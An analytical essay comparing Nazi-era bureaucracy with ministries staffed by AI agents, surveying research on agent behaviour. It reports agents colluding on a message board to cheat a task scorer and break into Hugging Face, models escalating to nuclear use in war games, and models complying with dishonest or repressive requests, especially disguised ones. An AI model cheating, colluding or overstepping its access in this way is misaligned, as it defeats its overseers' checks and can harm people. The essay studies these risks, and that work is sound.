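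Arkin had hoped that robots would report soldiers' crimes. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to do it, but they didn't look for one. One agent that noticed an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but addressed the call to the board.

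The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI set the dates, limited the work to seven questions it had agreed with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the agents' point of view. They also had no time to check the counts of motives carefully.

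In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that the impossible tasks were a significant cause. This seems to explain why the agents began to cheat, but it explains less well why they then sacrificed their own results for others. It also affects how to interpret the 90 percent figure, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and most had come across it while looking for a way to cheat. An ordinary agent with a feasible task might have ignored the invitation.

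The attack also lost momentum fairly quickly. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, probably because something outside their control ended them, and the rest had found little useful information about the scorer. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating lost interest when Hugging Face turned out to have no connection with its task, whereas a believer such as Eichmann would have been harder to discourage.

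### Rival states in simulated crises

In war games, AI agents usually play hostile states, so they have opponents but no common superior. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that all five models tested escalated at first and none had de-escalated by the end. Those models are now very old, but later ones have produced similar results.

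In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns.

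Payne's design exaggerated the worst outcomes somewhat. Chance occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, a rule that *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes. This rule caused two of the three cases in which a player reached all-out nuclear war. But it can't explain the lack of concessions, which was the models' own choice.

The games between copies of one model are the most relevant to a ministry, which might well use the same model in all its offices. Claude playing Claude escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. GPT-5.2 playing itself lasted the full 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so these results are little more than anecdotes, but they show that agents with identical training can escalate against each other.

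League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own aims, and they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave one side more tactical weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

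Panda and Reddie blame such escalation on training data that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the game's goals. They ran each version only a few times, and their players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say why their first two results differ from Payne's. But players could also describe their own moves in the peaceful versions, so the new goal is the most likely reason for the change in the third.

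Payne's results also suggest that a model's behavior depends more on its circumstances than on any fixed aggressiveness. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. A model that looked restrained in an untimed test might behave differently in an office with a quota to fill by the end of the month.

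Instructions can also restrain the players. Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of Rivera's game with a small model that had received little safety training. In one variant they added fewer than 50 words, asking each country to think privately about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.4 to 2.8, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Making the model's choices less random cut the score by 48 percent. With the added words, the countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but their score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without them.

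These games are a poor match for the Nazi agencies in one important respect. States in a war game threaten each other, and a state that escalated in Payne's games risked a nuclear reply. Göring, Himmler and the Gauleiter were competing for Hitler's approval, and they could all gain at the expense of the Jews, who could not retaliate. A persecuting agency therefore risked much less, so the games may understate how far agents would go against people who can't hit back.

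### Does discussion make models more extreme?

People who discuss an issue with others of similar views often come away with a more extreme version of what they already thought. Psychologists call this group polarization. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an experiment in Colorado in which liberals moved left on three political issues after talking among themselves, while conservatives moved right. If language models did the same, a panel of agents that began with a mildly harsh proposal might end up recommending a very harsh one.

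Groups of AI agents don't seem to push one another further reliably. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested three models in group discussions under different rules. A rule that had agents express their values produced more discussion but no more polarization, and none of the other rules clearly increased polarization either. In earlier research surveyed in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), some networks of agents formed echo chambers and polarized much as people do, while in other simulations the agents came to agree because they accepted arguments more readily than they rejected them.

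Studies more often find agreement among agents. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama models held 362 debates under a neutral moderator, without being told to reach a consensus. Their final positions scored 0.88 on a measure of agreement after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. The title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that models may even agree too much.

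A tendency to agree can moderate a group by drawing its extreme members toward the middle, but it can also silence the one member who objects. Kurt Blome's letter about the tuberculosis patients mattered because he didn't go along with what Greiser, Koppe and the Security Police had already accepted. Agents that accept arguments more readily than they reject them would be bad at raising such objections.

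The direction in which a group converges also matters. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed moral statements in groups and then rated them privately. The groups were more utilitarian than single models, meaning readier to judge an act by its total consequences even if it harms someone. Greiser defended his plan in roughly these terms when he argued that the patients were a danger to German settlers. A utilitarian who gave the patients' lives equal weight would have rejected the plan, so the effect of such a shift depends on whose welfare the agents have learned to count.

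### Why some groups escalate and others settle

The studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation. What the agents could gain by going further seems to matter more than whether they were rivals:

| Setting | One judge for all? | Gain from going further | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Yes, a simulated audience | The audience's preference | Slightly more harmful content in nine of ten cases |
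| Wijk and colleagues | Yes, the scorer the agents expected | A pass on a task they couldn't solve honestly | Most agents on the board joined the attack |
| Payne | No | Territory and victory | Frequent nuclear use, no concessions |
| League and Dawson, players set their own aims | No | None set by the game | Both sides avoided war |
| League and Dawson, one side told to prevail | No | The assigned objective | Nuclear use |
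| *The Social Laboratory* | No | None | Strong agreement |

Groups escalated when they had a goal that milder means would not achieve, and settled when they were only talking or could choose their own aims. Elbaum and Panter found that a group with a goal escalates less when told to consider restraint.

Differences between agents, or between repeated runs of one agent, can also start an escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice in single questions, with no opponent involved. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. When asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. A ministry with one such adviser would sometimes get an extreme proposal by chance, while one with a thousand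 would get them constantly. If the agents could see which extreme proposals had worked, they could copy them.

AI agents appear to have pushed one another further on the message board, where one agent's success drew in most of the others. This resembles the Warthegau, where officials seem to have acted before Berlin did. In a large enough group, someone will try a radical measure first. Whether it spreads then depends greatly on whether the others learn that it succeeded and whether anyone stops them from repeating it.

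### Days on a message board, years in a ministry

Premise 4 is therefore false for groups as well, at least as a general rule. AI agents can push one another further without hating anyone, wanting a career or even competing. They don't always do so, but they are likely to when they have a demanding target, a single standard of success and shared records of what has worked. A persecuting ministry would tend to create these conditions anyway. The premise would hold better in a ministry that kept its agents apart, gave them achievable tasks and let them report to someone with the authority to say no.

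None of this evidence involves a policy of persecution, and most of it covers short periods. Payne's games lasted at most 40 turns, and the investigators followed the message board for less than a week. Nazi agencies had budgets, staff and legal powers that grew with each success, and their rivalries hardened over eight years before the systematic killing began. No laboratory game has let an agent build up an office of its own, so nobody knows whether AI agents would defend one against other agents as Göring or the Labour Front did.

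The board offers some evidence that a group's practices can outlast its members. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a successor with more working time. After the period the investigators studied, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. A ministry's shared files would preserve precedents at least as well.

The agents also moved much faster than the officials had. Greiser waited eight weeks for Himmler's consent in principle to the tuberculosis plan, and Blome's objection arrived more than six months after Greiser's letter, still in time to stop the plan. On 11 July, hundreds of agents had joined the attack within hours of the first success, so an objection that took months would have come far too late.

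## Losing zeal and refusal together: what decides the net effect

Premise 5, that giving officials' work to AI agents would remove refusal, holds only if the agents would refuse less often than the officials did. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI models by giving both the same dishonest instructions.

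### People and AI models given the same instructions

The first of two tasks was to report the results of ten die rolls, and each roll paid from 1 cent for a reported one to 6 cents for a reported six. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for an agent who would report for them. Some asked for honest reports, while others told the agent to cheat for the maximum. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to OpenAI's GPT-4.

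In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, nearly all the human and machine agents followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent. In a second task, the agents declared someone's earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to hide all the earnings, people complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 61 percent.

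GPT-4 still complied and many people still refused when each received the instructions meant for the other, so the gap didn't arise because people write differently to machines. Three other models also mostly complied in the die-roll task. Reminders about honesty helped somewhat, but only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's own instructions, worked well on all four models, and a principal who wanted the cheating would have no reason to add one.

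These models are now old, the stakes were a few cents, and the people who refused risked only a small bonus. Browning estimates that in Reserve Police Battalion 101, where refusing meant leaving the shooting to one's comrades, at most a fifth of the men assigned to the firing squads refused. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often officials would refuse a regime. It is better evidence that a model without a specific prohibition can comply where many people would not.

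Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the instructions. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest, compared with about 75 percent when they had to write exact rules for a machine. When they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. People asked for more dishonesty when they didn't have to spell it out. An official who would hesitate to write an order to evict Jewish families might find it easier to give an AI agent a target for vacant flats. The increase in dishonesty came mainly from the dial, because people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked machines for little or no more cheating than they asked of other people.

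### Requests to help with repression

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests abuses closer to persecution than cheating at dice. The researchers wrote 585 requests for help with abuses such as censorship, surveillance, propaganda and war crimes, and gave them to eight models. An automated classifier judged whether each answer supplied the harmful help. When the researchers didn't try to trick them, the models helped with between 0 percent (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) and 28 percent (Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download) of the requests involving human rights violations. For surveillance, the range was 6 to 36 percent.

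All eight models helped with surveillance more often than with human rights violations or war crimes, and a second classifier gave the same result for seven of them. Surveillance may look more like ordinary administration. Much of the Nazi persecution also looked that way, since officials had to register people and their property before anyone could expropriate or deport them.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall found a much larger gap of this kind in newer models. In March 2026 he tested five of them on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When he disguised the requests as routine programming work on software whose repressive purpose was plain from the code,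 all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In a rare refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption.

AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human raters. But the difference between the answers to direct and disguised requests is too large for scoring errors to explain easily. This difference matters because a ministry divides its work into small tasks anyway, and could give one agent the database, another the addresses and a third the letters without disguising anything.

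Human officials also did small parts of the work, and most did so without objecting. But they lived in the society they administered, and a clerk who registered Jewish property in 1938 almost certainly knew what the register was for. An AI agent may know only what is in its files, and Hall's models failed to act on the purpose even when the files showed it.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on requests to gain power or take it from others. The models refused 3 percent of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 15 percent of requests to make someone else lose power, and 24 percent of requests to take someone else's power for oneself. They refused to help take power from an individual 14 percent of the time, and from a whole society 41 percent. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the same models might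 behave differently in an office. The difference between 14 and 41 percent also concerns the number of people affected, so it provides little evidence about whether models would refuse more as the treatment of a small minority became harsher.

PowerBench found that models refused more often when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, especially when the request shifted power. This is some reassurance about a ministry in which AI agents pass orders to one another. But average refusal rates ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent across models, and models that refused power grabs tended to refuse other things too, so a government could choose a model near the bottom of the range.

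### Claude's constitution and its critics

Anthropic has tried to build refusal of this kind into its models. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reasoning is close to premise 5. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI does their work, that check may disappear, so Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to replace it.

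Under its constitution, Claude can openly decline a task, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people it legitimately works for. Human officials could also resist covertly. If Kurt Blome's testimony was true, he hid his opposition to killing the tuberculosis patients behind practical objections. A Claude agent in his post could have warned that enemy propaganda would exploit the killings, but pretending to share the aim would have been dishonest.

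Alongside the case for refusal, Hall sets out the criticism that a private company should not decide what a government may do. He writes that a request to score citizens' engagement could describe ordinary administration or the beginnings of repression, and the model often can't tell which. On this view, elected governments and courts should restrain officials, and models that refuse whatever sounds suspicious would be useless for most legitimate work. Hall quotes a similar complaint from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over how the military operates when the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude.

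This criticism is strong in a country with working courts and elections, but much weaker where the government itself is the persecutor. A model that deferred to the legal government would have helped draft the April 1933 law that expelled Jews from the German civil service. But a company has to train its model before it knows which kind of government will use it.

Another criticism is that the safeguard fails against the people it is most important to stop. In his newsletter Free Systems, Hall writes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails, so restraining them requires rules outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 supports him. It mentions a "helpful only" version of the model, made during training, that has no safeguards. It also includes a measure of willingness to undermine liberal democracy, based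 on Hall's test. Opus 4.8 cooperated with misuse much less than earlier comparable models, but it still occasionally helped simulated users who wanted to build weapons.

### Refusals that serve a regime

Refusal doesn't always protect a government's victims. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government in each request. Models from Chinese companies were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign democracy or an invented country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government.

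The researchers can't say whether Chinese regulation caused this, since the models also differ in training data and many other ways. But the pattern matches earlier findings that Chinese censorship tolerates a good deal of criticism while suppressing attempts to organize. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), applications built on many major models could inadvertently spread speech restrictions that may reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle criticism.

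A persecuting state might therefore want AI agents that refuse many requests. They could compile a register for the ministry but refuse to help the people on it write a petition. A high overall refusal rate is weak evidence that a model would restrain its government, because that depends on whose requests it refuses.

### How far premise 5 holds

Premise 5 is false as a statement about AI in general. Some models refuse openly repressive requests more reliably than most of the men at Józefów refused to shoot. If a government could not modify such a model and openly asked it for repression, the model might refuse more often than the government's own officials would.

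Premise 5 is mostly true for a state determined to persecute, because that state would choose and prepare its own agents. It could pick a permissive model or retrain one whose weights are public. Even changing a model's instructions has some effect. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction made 15 of 17 models promote authoritarianism more than they did without it, though this finding concerns what models express, not which orders they refuse. The state could also divide the work so that no single task looked repressive.

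A ministry could also find out in advance what its agents would do by testing a planned order on several models, and then employ the ones that complied. Major Trapp did not learn which of his men would step forward until he made his offer on the morning of the massacre. A policeman who had declined to shoot would remember it, and so would his comrades, but if an agent refused later, the ministry could put the same request to a fresh copy with no memory of having refused.

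On the other hand, refusal by AI agents could be much more complete than refusal by officials. If 15 percent of officials refuse an order, the other 85 percent can usually do the work, but if a ministry relies on one model and that model refuses, the work stops until the ministry finds a replacement. This could stop a government that had already dismissed its staff and had no other usable model. With capable downloadable models available, only a badly prepared government would end up in that position.

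### The trade-off in numbers

Replacing officials with AI agents would probably remove refusal, and it might also remove initiative from below. A simple model can illustrate how these two effects trade off, using invented numbers that don't estimate any real regime.

Suppose a persecution proceeds in rounds. Its severity *S* starts at 1 and grows each round by a push from above, *a*, and a push from below, *b*. Officials or agents refuse a share *r* of the orders. The harm in each round is the severity times the share of orders carried out:

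*S* in the next round = *S* × (1 + *a* + *b*)

Total harm = the sum over all rounds of *S* × (1 − *r*)

The push from below is a net figure. Officials like Greiser add to it, and officials like Blome reduce it by arguing against a measure before it becomes an order. Refusal in the model covers only orders the leadership has already given.

Suppose that with human officials severity grows by 5 percent a round from above and 20 percent from below, and that officials refuse 15 percent of orders. AI agents take no initiative and refuse nothing, so severity grows by only 5 percent. Over five rounds, the harm is as follows:

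| Round | Severity with officials | Harm with officials | Severity and harm with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| Total | | 6.98 | 5.53 |

The AI agents do about 21 percent less harm in total, but they do more in the first round, when nothing has escalated yet and only the missing refusals matter. Their running total stays higher until the third round, so with these numbers, a persecution that ended after two rounds would be worse with AI agents. The slower growth in harm would matter more the longer the persecution lasted.

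The result reverses under fairly modest changes. With everything else as before, AI agents do more harm than officials in any of these cases:

- Severity under the AI agents grows by more than about 17 percent a round, from whatever source.
- The AI agents carry out over about 26 percent more work than the ministry had for its officials to do.
- The officials would have refused more than about 33 percent of their orders.

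The last figure shows that the net effect depends heavily on which evidence about human refusal applies. Well under 33 percent of the men at Józefów avoided shooting, whereas people in the die-roll experiment refused 58 percent of the instructions to cheat. With that experiment's compliance rates, 42 percent for people and 93 percent for AI, the officials' total falls to 3.45 and the AI agents' total is 5.14. The battalion seems the better guide to a persecuting state, because its members faced real victims and pressure from comrades and superiors. But it was one unit in an occupied country, and officials at home might have refused more or less often.

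The 26 percent threshold looks easy to pass, since AI agents are easily copied and don't sleep. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the labour needed for mass surveillance, and cites the Nazi regime's use of IBM machines as an earlier case of technology serving persecution. More clerical work doesn't always produce more harm, though. Eichmann's office had to pause the deportations in December 1942 because the army needed the trains, and AI agents would not have fixed that shortage.

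### Changing the assumptions

The table varies one part of the model at a time. It keeps the original figures except where the first column says otherwise.

| Assumption | Harm with officials | Harm with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.98 | 5.53 |
| Officials' refusal rises with severity, from 15 to 37 percent | 5.99 | 5.53 |
| Officials never refuse | 8.21 | 5.53 |
| AI agents also refuse 15 percent | 6.98 | 4.70 |
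| The ruler supplies 20 points of the 25 percent growth | 6.98 | 7.44 |
| AI agents push as hard from below as officials did | 6.98 | 8.21 |

If officials refuse more often as the policy gets worse, more of their refusals come in the rounds where refusing prevents the most harm. In the table, AI agents still do less harm than officials, but only by 8 percent. If the officials' refusal rate started at 20 percent instead of 15 and rose in the same proportion, the officials would do less harm than the agents.

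This case resembles one in which a ruler orders troops to fire on crowds of their own people, the situation Human Rights Watch had in mind when it warned about weapons that never mutiny. It doesn't fit Battalion 101 well, because the men who refused there remained a small minority while others began to volunteer. People can get used to what they are doing, and then refusal may fall as severity rises.

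Fear can produce officials who never refuse. Stalin's Great Terror comes close to this case, since regional officials kept asking to exceed their quotas. AI agents that kept to the first quotas of Order 00447 would have removed strong pressure from below to raise them, and there was very little refusal to lose. Replacing officials would help most here, provided that Moscow didn't raise the quotas on its own. Mao's Great Leap Forward is similar, since county officials were also frightened.

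**AI agents that keep some refusal.** If AI agents take no initiative and still refuse 15 percent of orders, they do a third less harm than the officials. The closest real case is a government that depends on commercial models and can't make their developers remove the safeguards. Such a government probably still has courts and independent companies, so it is less likely to carry out a persecution on the Nazi scale. This case is most plausible early on, when an elected government has begun to abuse its power but doesn't yet control the developers.

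**A ruler who needs no proposals.** In this case the ruler drives most of the escalation, and officials add only 5 points. Replacing them with AI agents removes little escalation but all the refusal, so the agents do more harm than the officials would. When total growth is 25 percent, the agents do more harm once the ruler supplies more than about two thirds of that growth.

Nazi Germany from the spring of 1942 resembles this case, at least in Longerich's account of the murders as a systematic programme. The earlier years are closer to the original figures, since mayors and commissioners were adding restrictions that Berlin had not ordered. Even for those years, assuming that officials pushed four times as hard as the leadership is generous to the argument for AI, because it is hard to show that the subordinates whom AI might replace changed the outcome. If officials and the leadership pushed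 equally hard, the AI agents would still do less harm, 6.42 against 6.98.

**AI agents that supply initiative.** AI agents that push from below as hard as the officials did produce the worst result in the table, because they combine the officials' zeal with perfect obedience. Even a weaker push, of about 12 points, is enough for them to cause more harm than the officials did.

No past regime fits this case exactly. The closest would be Hitler's Germany if everyone had followed Willikens's advice and nobody had waited for orders. A ministry could create something similar by giving its agents vague goals, sharing what worked among them and keeping the agents that achieved the most.

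There is some evidence that AI would supply initiative of this kind in propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from real information operations by authoritarian states. Most helped at least some of the time. Some invented details and made the output more harmful than the claim they were given, while others complied but toned it down. The model of the net effect does not treat agents that soften their output as a separate case, but they would reduce harm much as partial refusal does. Human officials could do the same by carrying out an order slowly or badly.

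### What the numbers leave out

The model counts each refusal as harm prevented, which is often wrong. When some of the men at Józefów stepped out, others did the shooting. If a regime can always replace officials who refuse, their refusals keep them from taking part but save nobody, and the officials' total in the original case rises from 6.98 to 8.21. Losing refusal would then do the victims no further harm. Refusal matters more when the person refusing has a rare skill, controls a signature that the policy requires, or can persuade a superior. Blome's letter could still persuade Himmler because Blome wrote it before there was a final order.

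A regime can also dismiss everyone who refuses and promote the eager. Then *r* falls and *b* rises over time, so AI agents look better by comparison in later rounds. But the regime could select its AI agents just as strictly. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

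Adding up the rounds also treats severity as a single quantity. A decree closing medical schools to Jewish students and a mass shooting differ in more than degree. Suppose killing begins when severity reaches 2. With officials, that happens in round five. With AI agents, if severity grows 5 percent a round, it happens in round 16. That delay could matter more than the totals, because in the meantime people might escape, or the regime might lose a war or fall. This is probably the best reason to care about slower escalation, but it depends on the leadership not jumping straight to killing.

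The leadership's push might also change. The model keeps it at 5 percent after the officials have gone, but a ruler who no longer receives proposals can ask for them. The dial experiment suggests that he and his ministers might also ask for worse things if they only had to set a goal. If their push rose from 5 to 17 percent, it would cancel the advantage of the AI agents.

Officials contributed skill as well as eagerness. Suhr worked out how to make deportees pay for their own deportation, and the men from the "euthanasia" programme brought their knowledge of gassing to Belzec. In the model, such inventions are only part of the push from below, so AI agents without initiative would invent nothing. But an agent that never proposes anything could still be very good at finding a method when asked. Agents at OpenAI found a way into Hugging Face within days, starting from an obstacle and a goal.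 In a persecution run by such agents, the orders might escalate slowly while each one did far more damage.

Using AI agents could make a killing easier or harder to keep secret. Officials are potential witnesses, and Täubner's men talked and sent photographs home. If AI agents did the paperwork, fewer people would know, so a warning like Blome's that a killing could not stay secret would be less persuasive. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, since the instructions and the agents' work can stay on file. But a regime that owned the computers could delete those files, which is easier than silencing everyone who had worked on the policy.
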